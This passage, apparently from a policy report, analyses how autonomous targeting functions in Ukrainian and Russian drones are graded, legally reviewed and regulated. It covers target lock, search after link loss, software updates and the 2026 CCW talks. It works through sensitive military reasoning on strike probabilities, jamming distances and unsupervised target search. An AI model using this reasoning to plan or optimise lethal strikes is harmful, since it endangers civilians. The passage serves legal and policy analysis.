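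The number of other vehicles matters too. Let *d* be the chance that the software recognises the military lorry when it comes into view, *f* the chance that it mistakes any one civilian vehicle for a military lorry, and *n* the number of civilian vehicles in the area. If the drone comes across them in random order and attacks the first match, the chance that it attacks the right lorry is:

$$P = d \times \frac{1-(1-f)^{\,n+1}}{(n+1)\,f}$$

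With *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 and *n* = 20, this gives about a 57 percent chance that the drone attacks the right target. It attacks a civilian vehicle in about 40 percent of flights, even though the software correctly classifies 95 percent of civilian vehicles, because it has 20 chances to make a mistake. In the remaining few flights, it finds nothing. With an error rate of one percent, it would attack a civilian vehicle in about 10 percent of flights.

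If the military lorry has already driven off, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle rises to 64 percent with the five percent error rate, because the drone keeps searching until something matches or its battery runs out. A person who found no lorry could end the search without attacking anything.

These inputs are invented, and five percent may be generous for a road where soldiers drive civilian vans. Real errors would also be less independent than the formula assumes, because a model that mistakes a delivery van for an army lorry will probably do the same with the next van of that type.

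It is unclear whether any drone in Ukraine chooses its own targets. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described a Bumblebee that can distinguish a particular target from a database of them, lock on and complete the strike, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. "Without a pilot" may refer only to the last stretch of the flight, after a person has confirmed the target. That would fit what a source close to the manufacturer said, that the company does not support autonomous selection. Settling the question would require jamming a Bumblebee before its operator had confirmed a target and observing what it did.

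The 2012 version of the US directive required designers of unmanned semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select and attack targets an operator had not already chosen. A drone built that way could still finish an attack on a lorry the operator had marked. If the operator hadn't marked a target, the drone would have to turn back or come down, and the crew would lose a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment.

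Jamming may cut the link at any point. The ICRC's reasoning about activation therefore suggests that a crew that leaves the search function on has to judge before launch whether an unsupervised search of that road would be acceptable.

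## Can a grade hold when the software changes in the field?

A search function that starts when the link fails may be only a setting, which a crew or an engineer can change between one flight and the next. The weapons behind the published frameworks change much more slowly. Someone grading Phalanx or Brimstone can usually take six things for granted:

- One name stands for one design.
- Everyone knows who makes it.
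- New versions arrive years apart.
- Somebody tested the weapon before troops used it.
- Crews trained on it for long enough to learn its limits.
- Enough detail is public for an outsider to check the grade.

Some of these conditions are rules. The US directive, which CNAS (2023) published with comments, requires rigorous verification of hardware and software as well as realistic testing. Other conditions describe the weapons that diplomats and researchers had in mind. Even the Lancet meets these conditions only loosely. It has one name and a known maker, but what its operators saw on their screens changed at least twice between autumn 2023 and March 2024, and its manual is secret.

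### One name, many drones

Ukrainian companies often develop guidance separately from the drones that carry it. The Fourth Law's module fits between the two rails that normally hold an FPV drone's front camera, and CSIS reports that dozens of manufacturers have integrated it. The maker of ZIR supplies presets for quadcopters with propellers of seven to ten inches. For fixed-wing drones, it supplies only the wiring and essential components, and the drone's manufacturer decides where to put the camera and how to balance the weight. Two drones that carry ZIR may therefore differ in their camera angle on a target and in their response to the same steering command.

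CSIS regards this separation as a strength, because a company can replace the target recognition software without redesigning the drone. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a less flexible arrangement, in which each guidance system is tuned to a particular airframe and crews can't swap it in the field. Instead, teams pick a configuration for the mission, with a day or night camera and an algorithm for chasing, intercepting or diving.

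The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because CSIS is describing what a manufacturer can do in a workshop, and its ZIR example needs manual adjustment for every new type of drone. Once a workshop has fitted a drone's hardware, it probably stays fairly stable. This helps anyone keeping a list of configurations, but the software on the same drone can still change.

It is also hard to say who made the drone. Seven Ukrainian companies were producing drones in 2022, according to Molloy, and by 2025 more than 500 were producing FPV drones. A single drone may combine a frame from one company, a guidance module from another and an autopilot such as ArduPilot, whose open-source code ZIR's developers use. Euromaidan Press reports that most developers run their recognition models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. At the CSIS event in May 2025, Bendett said much of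 Russia's drone development had shifted from a few large defence firms to volunteers and startups.

Soldiers then make changes of their own. One of Molloy's interviewees says that an off-the-shelf Mavic can fly three kilometres, but that his unit's antennas and signal boosters let it fly 15 kilometres out and back if there is no jamming. The area within reach of the launch point grows 25-fold:

$$\pi \times 3^2 \approx 28 \text{ km}^2 \qquad\qquad \pi \times 15^2 \approx 707 \text{ km}^2$$

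If range is the only limit on where a drone can go, the new antenna loosens that limit considerably, and the change would not appear in any manufacturer's brochure.

Some of this variety may be temporary. Molloy writes that the industry has begun to move from a "zoo of drones" towards standard, modular designs. Ten standard types would be much easier to assess than hundreds, even if the software on all ten kept changing.

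### Weeks between versions

Before 2022, drones took years to go from research to evaluation. Bendett said the cycle had shrunk to weeks, or at most several months, and Molloy also measures it in weeks. Another of Molloy's interviewees says that hardware, software, circuit boards and radio frequencies all changed within one year of FPV use. The evidence for specific Russian updates is weaker. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that data collected from ZALA's loitering munitions showed their AI "getting better and better", but he sells a competing product and gave no dates or measurements.

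Many of these changes have little effect on human control. A new radio frequency may improve it by letting the pilot keep the video feed for longer. Retraining the recognition software matters more, because it can change which objects the drone treats as targets.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers tend to build small models for narrow jobs because cheap chips can run them and engineers can retrain them quickly. These models also go out of date fast. In 2022 the volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team trained models to spot Russian equipment in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the cameras had little Russian traffic left to film, and the models became much less useful. The team had to turn to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

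The enemy also tries to make recognition software fail. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spider's Web, Russian forces painted their aircraft differently and put tyres on them to confuse the software. The obvious response is to retrain it on pictures of the disguised aircraft.

Collecting the data for a software update need not take long, judging by Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. It then updates every listening station remotely. Zvook isn't a weapon, though, and updating thousands of drones in crates would presumably be slower.

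An update can improve the hit rate while increasing the risk to bystanders. Suppose the old version of a model recognises 80 of 100 tanks and mistakes two of 100 civilian vans for military vehicles. The new version recognises 90 of the tanks but mistakes six of the vans. Crews would notice that the drone was finding more tanks, but they might take much longer to notice that it was also misidentifying more vans.

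If each update has a chance *q* of changing at least one grade, and the updates are independent, the chance that a full set of grades still holds after *n* updates is:

$$P = (1-q)^n$$

Suppose the software is updated monthly and each update has a 10 percent chance (*q* = 0.1) of changing the grades. With these invented figures, the grades have a 73 percent chance of lasting three months and a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. Published research has already been overtaken in this way, as Watts and Bode's entry on the Lancet was out of date within a year, once the target lock appeared.

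### Testing, training and encryption

According to CSIS, Ukraine's Avengers team keeps a set of images for testing new recognition models and never uses them for training. The set includes tanks in different colours, hidden in bushes or covered with anti-drone nets, and lets the team estimate how often a model raises a false alarm. Vetted companies can also train their models in the ministry's protected system, on footage that matches their own drone's camera and altitude.

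Testing on stored footage takes far less time than test flights, because a computer can quickly process the hundreds of clips needed to show a low error rate. The test would not cover the tracker, the flight controls or a camera blurred by rain. CSIS does not report that companies must pass such a test before they send an update to the front.

A whole product may get its first serious trial in combat. According to Asters, a Ukrainian law firm, Resolution 489 approved a government procedure for buying innovative military products, using them experimentally in combat and then codifying them, which means formally entering them in the army's catalogue. The defence ministry says there was previously no separate procedure for buying such products for trials, and that they reached units unsystematically. The new procedure should make it easier to trace who has which product, but it puts combat use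 before formal approval, the reverse of the usual order for older weapons.

Training for the autonomous functions takes a day at most. That may be reasonable, because the pilot has less to do once the software flies the final approach. ZIR's maker provides videos and written instructions, works with drone schools, and asks new pilots what they find difficult. But a short course can't replace experience of what misleads the tracker, and some of that experience may no longer apply after a software update.

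Simpler software has an advantage here. Kostiuk and colleagues note that basic trackers need no training data, and that VGI-9 relies mainly on deterministic algorithms, which always give the same response to the same input. An unchanged trained network can also be deterministic, but its mistakes are harder to anticipate, and retraining may replace them with different ones.

Encryption makes it hard for outsiders to check any of this. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. VGI-9 also requires a PIN code before each mission to unlock its targeting function. These precautions are sensible in a war, but without the code, an independent laboratory could not test a VGI-9 drone's targeting as Ukrainian investigators could test the Russian modules from Zaporizhzhia.

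Those Russian modules were unencrypted, so the public may know more about what one Molniya was programmed to attack than about the recognition software on many Ukrainian drones. Anyone can read ArduPilot's open-source code, but it doesn't show which settings a company chose or what the company's own recognition model does.

### One airframe, four configurations

Suppose a workshop builds a ten-inch quadcopter with a forward camera and a small onboard computer that can run any of four software configurations. In each case, a pilot is looking for a military lorry on a road, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 400 metres from it. At 20 metres per second, the drone would take another 20 seconds to reach the lorry.

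1. *Hand-flown.* The computer does no guiding. The pilot has chosen the lorry and lined up on it, but the drone falls short when the link fails.
2. *Image tracker.* The pilot has marked the lorry, and the drone follows that patch of the image to impact.
3. *Tracker with recognition.* The software has drawn a box around the lorry and the pilot has confirmed it. The drone continues, and the network helps keep the mark on something that looks like a lorry.
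4. *Search after link loss.* The software has drawn boxes around two vehicles, but the pilot has not confirmed either. The drone chooses one and attacks it.

While the link works, the four configurations have nearly the same grades, so the table gives only the grades after the link fails.

| Criterion | Hand-flown | Image tracker | Tracker with recognition | Search after link loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
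| Human choice of target | Met | Met | Met, or partly met if the pilot only glanced at the box | Not met |
| Understanding of the weapon | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met, but not knowable for a new version | Not knowable |
| Knowledge of the scene | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Limits on area and time | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met, unless the software enforces a boundary |
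| Limits on target type | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met, unless the software reliably attacks only military types |
| Ability to abort | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Accountability | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met, if someone recorded the setting |

Adding the image tracker changes no grades, but the tracker can carry a warhead for another 20 seconds towards people the pilot can no longer see, whereas the hand-flown drone falls within a few seconds. Four grades are too coarse to show this difference, so an assessor should also give the time to impact.

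The fourth configuration makes the big change, though it may differ from the third by a single setting. The two would have behaved identically if the pilot had confirmed the lorry before the jamming began. A crew could fly the drone for weeks without discovering that someone had switched on the search function.

ZIR may already have most of the necessary parts. CSIS writes that, by using ArduPilot, the kit can operate without communications on uploaded missions "to locate and neutralize targets within a specified zone". This may be a development goal rather than something crews were using, because CSIS mentions it while describing the company's work towards full autonomy and says elsewhere that fully autonomous systems had not reached the battlefield. If the function works, the specified zone could improve the grade for limits on area and time.

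Someone watching from the roadside might not be able to tell the four configurations apart. They might recognise the hand-flown drone because it falls short, but a drone with a tracker can also lose its target and crash. The other three can all fly down the road and hit a lorry. A drone turning back and forth over the road might be searching by itself, but a pilot looking for a target would fly the same way, so the observer would need to know when the link failed.

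Wreckage wouldn't show which configuration a drone was using either, since all four use the same airframe, camera and computer. Only the software settings or a mission log would show the difference.

### When does an update need a new weapons review?

*Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* (ICRC) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty binds Ukraine and Russia, which are both parties to the protocol. Legal scholars disagree about whether it also binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States, which reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

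The duty of legal review seems to cover a guidance module even though it contains no explosive. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) says that target acquisition equipment, data links and software for processing target data all need legal review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) treats sensors and software as part of a weapon system when they are critical to an attack. Ukraine has begun to codify guidance modules as separate items, which speeds up purchasing, but reviewers would still have to consider what each module does once it is on an armed drone. An army also cannot simply accept the manufacturer's word that its product is lawful.

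It is less clear when an update makes an existing weapon "new". Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Software that defends a country's computer networks would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack an enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. The British policy he cites is broader, since it requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

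The US Army requires a new review if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough for West Point's Lieber Institute. *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War*, another Lieber Institute article, also notes that changes made in the field can require a review.

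Applied to the drones in this war, Buchan's test and the US Army's rule would probably give these answers:

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new radio frequency | Probably not | The pilot still chooses and attacks targets in the same way |
| Target lock on a drone that pilots used to fly by hand | Yes | The drone can now finish an attack without a pilot |
| Recognition software that can adjust the pilot's mark | Probably | The software now influences which object the drone hits |
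| Search after link loss | Yes, unless the first review covered this mode | The software now selects targets |
| Retraining on pictures of disguised vehicles | Unclear | The function is the same, but the mistakes may differ |
| A lower minimum score for matching a target | Unclear | Changing one number could make the drone accept a different vehicle |

Retraining is the hardest case. McKee and Colclough describe an exercise in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them. An army might then need to update its software within hours. McKee and Colclough want the US Army to decide when retraining requires a new review, but they don't suggest a threshold.

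The amount of code changed is a poor guide to whether a grade still holds, because a small edit can alter which target the software chooses and a complete rewrite may not. It would make more sense to run the old and new versions on the same footage and count the objects they treat differently. A lawyer could then review those objects, especially any civilian vehicles that only the new version would attack.

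Reviews of these changes have to be done quickly. Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024, according to CSIS, or about one every two days, not counting software updates. McKee and Colclough call the US Army's centralised review process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with such innovation. They propose that lawyers in combat units write preliminary reviews, or that regional headquarters review modifications to a basic system the army has already approved.

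Buchan accepts that commanders can carry out reviews with their legal advisers, but he doubts that they always have the technical knowledge to assess AI or access to engineers who do. A unit lawyer could easily spot a new search mode, but without test results would have little chance of noticing that a retrained model confuses vans with army lorries.

Little is publicly known about what either side does in practice. Ukraine's voluntary report on how it implements humanitarian law covers the legal review of new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL*. Brave1, the state platform for military technology, offers developers legal guidance along with grants and testing facilities (The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*). Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) sets out drone guidelines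 based on the 1977 protocols and Ukrainian law, including a 2017 defence ministry order on applying humanitarian law. These sources show that Ukraine recognises the law and has some institutions for applying it, but they don't show whether a lawyer reviewed a particular version of VGI-9 or TFL-1.

States usually keep their reviews secret, as Buchan notes, so the lack of a published review would not prove that Ukraine or Russia had failed to carry one out. But of the more than 170 states that are parties to the protocol, SIPRI found fewer than 20 with a known formal review mechanism. When governments drafted the protocol, some proposed an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support (Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons and does not have to disclose the result.

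### Can anyone keep up?

An assessor can apply the criteria again after every software update. They concern what a person chose, saw and could stop in a particular use, and none of them depends on a product name.

Ten airframes, five modules, monthly updates and three modes would produce 10 × 5 × 12 × 3 = 1,800 configurations a year. But many of them would get the same grades, since a different frame or radio often changes nothing that matters to the grade. An engineer who knows the software could check the main points for each version fairly quickly: who confirms the target, what the drone does when the link fails, which types of object it will attack, and whether the pilot can cancel.

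A review can also set conditions that remain useful after an update. Buchan gives the example of an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but poorly at high speed on rough terrain in bad weather. The reviewer can pass those limits on to commanders. For an FPV drone, a rule against leaving the search function on over roads with civilian traffic would make sense no matter how often the developers retrained the model.

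Sceptics can reply that these questions concern how the drone is supposed to work. Finding out how it actually behaves requires tests in rain, in traffic and among similar vehicles, and the next version may arrive before the tests are finished. Units may have changed the antenna or the settings in the meantime, and the crew may not know which version is on board. An assessor outside the army has even less information if the software is encrypted.

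Delaying updates until the lawyers and testers caught up would have drawbacks too, because soldiers would be left with software that the enemy had already learned to fool. Some of its mistakes would only let a tank escape, but a model that has never seen a disguise could also fail to tell it apart from something civilian. A quick update may therefore protect bystanders, although nobody can be confident of this without comparing the old and new versions.

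Lawyers disagree about how to respond. The non-profit Article 36 (2016) suggested that states keep reviewing weapons after they enter service and conduct a further review if new evidence of harm emerges. Buchan rejects continuous review and would review a weapon again only after a material change. The Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* argues that legal review needs new methods to keep pace with drones. Buchan's approach would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to examine each update closely enough to tell whether the change is material.

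The sceptics are right that a grade attached to a name such as TFL-1 or Lancet may not hold when the software changes, but some grades for a specific configuration can. Retraining a recognition model need not change design decisions such as whether a person confirms the target, whether the drone searches after link loss and whether the pilot can cancel. Grades that depend on how well the model recognises objects, or how well crews can predict its mistakes, go out of date much sooner. After a routine retraining, an assessor could keep the grades for design decisions and retest the others.

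This works best for an army that controls its updates and records the software version and settings before each launch. Outsiders who have only a brochure and burnt wreckage may have to grade several possible configurations without knowing which one the drone used.

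## What other ways of grading and limiting these drones have been proposed?

An army that controls its software versions can grade a drone and also decide in advance where, when and in which mode crews may use it. Several proposals set out rules for this, and two earlier examples show how much the rules differ. In the first, the pilot of an FPV drone with target lock marks a lorry from 500 metres and immediately loses the link, 25 seconds before impact. In the second, a drone loses its link before the operator has confirmed any target, then searches the road by itself for its last five minutes of battery.

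### Grading by degree

The simplest schemes place weapons on a scale of autonomy. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses a scale from the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whose levels correspond to having a human in, on or out of the loop. The paper adds that the critical variable is the time between a failure and a person's correction of it.

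The length of time a drone can go uncorrected describes these drones better than the labels "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" do. After link loss, the drone with target lock is semi-autonomous because a pilot approved the lorry, but nobody can correct it, which is a defining feature of full autonomy. A slipped lock can go uncorrected for up to 25 seconds, while the searching drone can go uncorrected for 300 seconds.

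However, a useful scale would have to record what the software is allowed to decide as well as how long it has to decide. The locked drone normally spends its 25 seconds flying to a target that a person chose, while the other drone spends its 300 seconds searching for a target that nobody has chosen.

### Ratings and maps

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, calls the requirement that a person approve every strike "effectively dead". He would base the commander's responsibility on two decisions made before the attack.

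Under Carey's proposal, the commander first selects a program, which sets the types of target a drone may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. Carey's precedent is Aegis, a US naval air defence system whose commanders choose among preset modes rather than approving each interception. The commander then divides a map of the battlefield into cells, each with a risk class, a cap on autonomy and an expiry time. Each drone has a certified rating for each program and may act alone only where that rating is high enough for the cell.

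In a map cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable rating could find and attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher rating or a person in direct control. The crew loads the map before launch, so the drone can change modes at a boundary without a radio link. When a cell's time limit expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode.

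The map would change little for target lock in open country. In a village where the cap requires direct human control, the drone would have to break off its attack as soon as the link failed, 500 metres short of the lorry. That would protect the woman who steps out of her house near the lorry, but the drone would still have to come down somewhere with a live warhead. Carey does not explain how the most restrictive mode would apply to a drone already in its final dive.

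The searching drone would gain much more, because it would get a boundary and a time limit. In the earlier invented example, the drone attacked a civilian vehicle in about 40 percent of flights over a road with 20 of them. Cutting the software's error rate to one percent lowered that to about 10 percent. Confining the drone instead to a cell that is empty except for one stray civilian vehicle lowers it to about three percent, so a good map can protect bystanders more than a large improvement in the software.

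However, the map has to stay accurate. A car at 50 km/h crosses a one-kilometre cell in 72 seconds, so no one can assume a cell that was empty at launch is still empty five minutes later unless someone is watching the roads into it or soldiers have closed them.

The drone also has to know where it is. Carey relies on inertial navigation and an onboard clock, and he accepts that a drone's estimate of its position drifts when it has no outside reference. Jajcay's FPV drones had no inertial navigation at all. If a drone's position may be wrong by up to *e* metres, it has to stay at least that far inside the boundary. For a square cell with sides of length *L*, the share it can safely use is:

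$$\left(\frac{L-2e}{L}\right)^2$$

In a one-kilometre cell, a navigation error of 100 metres leaves 64 percent of the area usable, 250 metres leaves 25 percent, and 500 metres leaves none. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for autonomous use in a cell if the drone's drift exceeds the cell's tolerance. This is sensible, but it could exclude the cheapest drones unless their makers add camera-based navigation.

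### Is approval of each strike really untenable?

Carey argues that approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Target lock is a poor example of this because the pilot approves the target while the link still works, and Carey himself writes that the human contribution often ends at lock-on. A serious loss of control comes later, when jamming prevents the pilot from changing that decision.

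Carey also concedes that fibre-optic drones keep a link that nobody can jam. He cites estimates that the zone where movement is most dangerous extends 15 to 25 kilometres on each side of the front, which is also the typical range of a cable drone. Crews with cable drones and suitable ground can therefore reach much of that zone. Even among radio drones, enemy jammers brought down only 31 percent of the sorties in Jajcay's records.

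His premise is stronger for drones that fly far beyond the front, such as the V2U, and for an operator who has to supervise many drones at once. He is also right that someone who approves the software's suggestions in a few seconds may be exercising no judgement. But an army could respond by slowing the operator down or providing a better picture, without dropping approval. Jamming makes approval impossible on some missions, but not in most FPV attacks, where one pilot flies one drone to one target.

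Carey's own scheme also depends on direct human control in high-risk cells where a drone's rating is too low for it to act alone. If jamming cut off that control, the drone could not attack there.

### Who would certify, and how often?

Carey does not say who should do the certifying or how often. Manufacturers know their software best but benefit from high ratings. In Ukraine, the defence ministry's Avengers team could rate recognition software against its test images, but it also develops such software. A foreign laboratory would be more independent, but it would need access to encrypted code, which Ukrainian companies might reasonably refuse to give during a war.

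Annual certification would be too slow for software that developers retrain within weeks. With the invented update figures used earlier, only 28 percent of certificates would still be accurate when they expired. The certifier could run each retrained model on stored footage and repeat the flight tests only when the tracker or the response to link loss changed. The drone would also have to check that its software version matched the certificate before accepting a map. Otherwise a crew could fly an unrated update under an old rating.

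### A person for every target

In their 2023 study of loitering munitions, by contrast, Bode and Watts propose keeping direct human assessment of each target and adding limits on the weapon. The table applies their rules to the two drones.

| Rule | FPV drone with target lock | Drone that searches after link loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person directly assesses each target | Survives if an assessment before the lock is enough | Barred |
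| Limits on area and duration | Survives, preferably with a timer | Needs a boundary and a time limit that the drone enforces |
| No machine learning in targeting functions | A basic image tracker survives, but a neural network may not | Barred in practice, because current camera-based search relies on trained networks |
| No targeting of people | Survives against vehicles and equipment | The target list would have to exclude people |

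The difficult part of the first rule is deciding how long an assessment stays valid. If the assessment must stay current until impact, only drones with a cable or a reliable radio link comply. A cap on the time between lock and impact could be a compromise, but it is hard to set. At 20 metres per second, a 10-second cap allows a lock from 200 metres, which is within the range of many portable jammers. A 25-second cap allows a lock from 500 metres, but gives the pedestrian time to reach the lorry. Any cap short enough to keep the pilot's assessment current may defeat the module's purpose.

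The ban on machine learning would probably allow VGI-9, which relies mainly on deterministic algorithms, but it would rule out TFL-1 if holding a target lock counts as a targeting function. TFL-1's neural network may be what keeps the lock on the right lorry when the lorry passes behind trees, so the ban could increase strikes on the wrong target. Published data are not enough to tell whether it would.

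A narrower rule could let trained networks follow an object that a person marked but forbid them to pick a new one. The rule would need careful drafting, because a tracker that loses a marked lorry and then locks onto the closest match is partly following the old target and partly picking a new one.

Both armies attack soldiers with FPV drones. If the ban on targeting people covered targets that a pilot marks, it would end much of this use, and neither army is likely to accept that. An army could reasonably adopt a limited ban that forbids locks on people but still allows hand-flown attacks on them. A soldier can be wounded or surrender during the 25 seconds after link loss, and a tracker will not react to this, whereas a pilot flying by hand may see it.

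The ICRC (2026) restated its limits on targets in an August working paper, but these limits apply only to autonomous weapons. Since the ICRC doesn't count a lock on a chosen target as autonomous, they wouldn't affect the first drone. The second drone could search for tanks, but not for people or ordinary lorries carrying shells.

### Five seconds and a model card

*Hands on the Trigger* proposes two rules to the US Congress. They could affect equipment the Pentagon buys for Ukraine, such as Auterion's guidance kits, but would not bind Ukraine or Russia.

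The first rule would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it if a mission required, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences against fast-moving threats would be exempt. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and extra time helps less after about seven.

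The research behind the five-second threshold includes a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the road around them, which is a different task from judging a blurred lorry. The paper also argues that crews of Patriot air defence batteries had ten seconds or less, too little time to assess and override the system's recommendations before it shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq. Five seconds looks short by comparison, and the paper calls it a bare minimum that does not guarantee proper oversight.

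US policy classes target lock as semi-autonomous, so the rule might not apply to it. If it did, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 100 metres of its approach during the required five seconds. A pilot who spots the lorry at 500 metres could still lock on at 400, outside the range of a typical portable jammer. With TAF's Last Mile module, which locks onto moving ground targets from 150 metres, the pilot would have 50 metres left. The pilot in the intercepted Ukrainian clip, who took at most six seconds between prompt and lock, would be close to the limit.

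A five-second pause does not help with a drone that searches after losing its link, because no operator is connected to use the pause. The rule would bar such an attack unless a commander waived it, and commanders would want to waive it when links are jammed. If waivers became routine, the rule would restrict very little. The paper itself describes lost communications as both the strongest case for autonomy and the situation in which unintended attacks are most dangerous.

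The second rule would require a system to be certified before the government awards a contract for it. The system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also need a model card, a standard document that lists its training data, tested conditions, known failures and unsuitable uses.

A good card could fill the biggest gap in public knowledge of target lock by stating how often the tracker switches between similar vehicles, at what distance and in what weather. For a search function, it could rule out use over roads with civilian traffic. However, the paper assumes that choices made before a system enters service largely fix the conditions for human oversight. That is a fair description of Patriot, but not of a module whose developers keep changing its software. Each card would therefore need a version number, and the maker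 would have to issue a new card after any update that changed what the drone might hit.

### What the Geneva text covers

Diplomats at the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have drafted a definition that would determine which of these drones any future treaty covers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a non-binding report containing elements of a possible instrument.

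The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Such a weapon still met the definition if a person had set its target parameters, or if its users employed it only to destroy objects. A drone that finds and attacks empty lorries without an operator's intervention would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

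The September version has new wording in paragraph 25. Shortly before the group adopted it, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. He said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on the purpose it was designed for. Under his explanation, a weapon still meets the definition if people set a category of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if people determine a "specific group of targets" themselves, such as a particular formation.

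On that reading, the definition excludes a drone that can only follow what its pilot marked, because the pilot chose that particular lorry. It includes the drone that searches for a target after losing its link, because "military lorries on this road" is a category.

Many drones could have both functions. Under a capability test, a drone with a search setting counts as autonomous even if its crew never uses that setting. This resembles the US rule that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review, and it closes an obvious loophole. But it leaves open what "capable" means for cheap software. A drone with a camera, a computer and a recognition network may need only one software update to search by itself, and the chair's explanation does not cover that case.

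If purpose is irrelevant to the classification, a critic could argue that a tracker whose lock tends to slip from one lorry to another is capable of selecting a target. Decoys can mislead homing missiles in much the same way, so many of those missiles would also count as autonomous weapons under this argument, and governments are unlikely to accept it.

The chair's reading may not last. Turkey told the same meeting that the text describes paragraph 25 as without prejudice to future understandings. A week later, though, Colombia asked that future work build on the report and the chair's explanation, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

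The report requires control and human judgement for weapons inside the definition, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise both directly or indirectly. Carey's maps could plausibly count as indirect control, so the wording might permit the searching drone in some places.

Earlier drafts were stricter. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack, along with the words "predictable" and "reliable". Brazil's delegate confirmed in open session that the references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been removed.

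A requirement for human review would have ruled out the searching drone, because nobody can review a target that the software finds after the link has failed. Predictability corresponds to the criterion of understanding the weapon, and traceability corresponds to accountability. There is already little public evidence about how these drones meet either criterion. France and the United States also said that the group still had to work out how states should review modified systems, so the text offers little help with software updates.

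### The November 2026 conference

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

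Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a binding protocol again.

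About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The Russian and US positions are not identical, however.

Russia told the September session that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It described human control as important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings in November. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was dragging out the talks on purpose.

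The United States also resisted binding rules but took more interest in the text. In September it praised the definition and the passages on human judgement, and asked for several years of further work with more sessions. It also wanted states to voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian said the US delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept.

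LB.ua and RBC-Ukraine report that Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or would have accepted one. Both rely on The Guardian, and neither quotes a Ukrainian delegate. Supporting a protocol is also different from being willing to accept one. Such lists call for some caution because RBC-Ukraine puts France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules, while WGCU counts them as supporters.

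Ukraine's reported position does not necessarily conflict with its large purchases of guidance modules. If a protocol adopted the September definition as the chair explained it, Ukraine could accept the protocol and keep its drones with target lock. But it would have to defend or restrict drones that select their own targets, such as those that Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing in Crimea.

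### The argument from necessity

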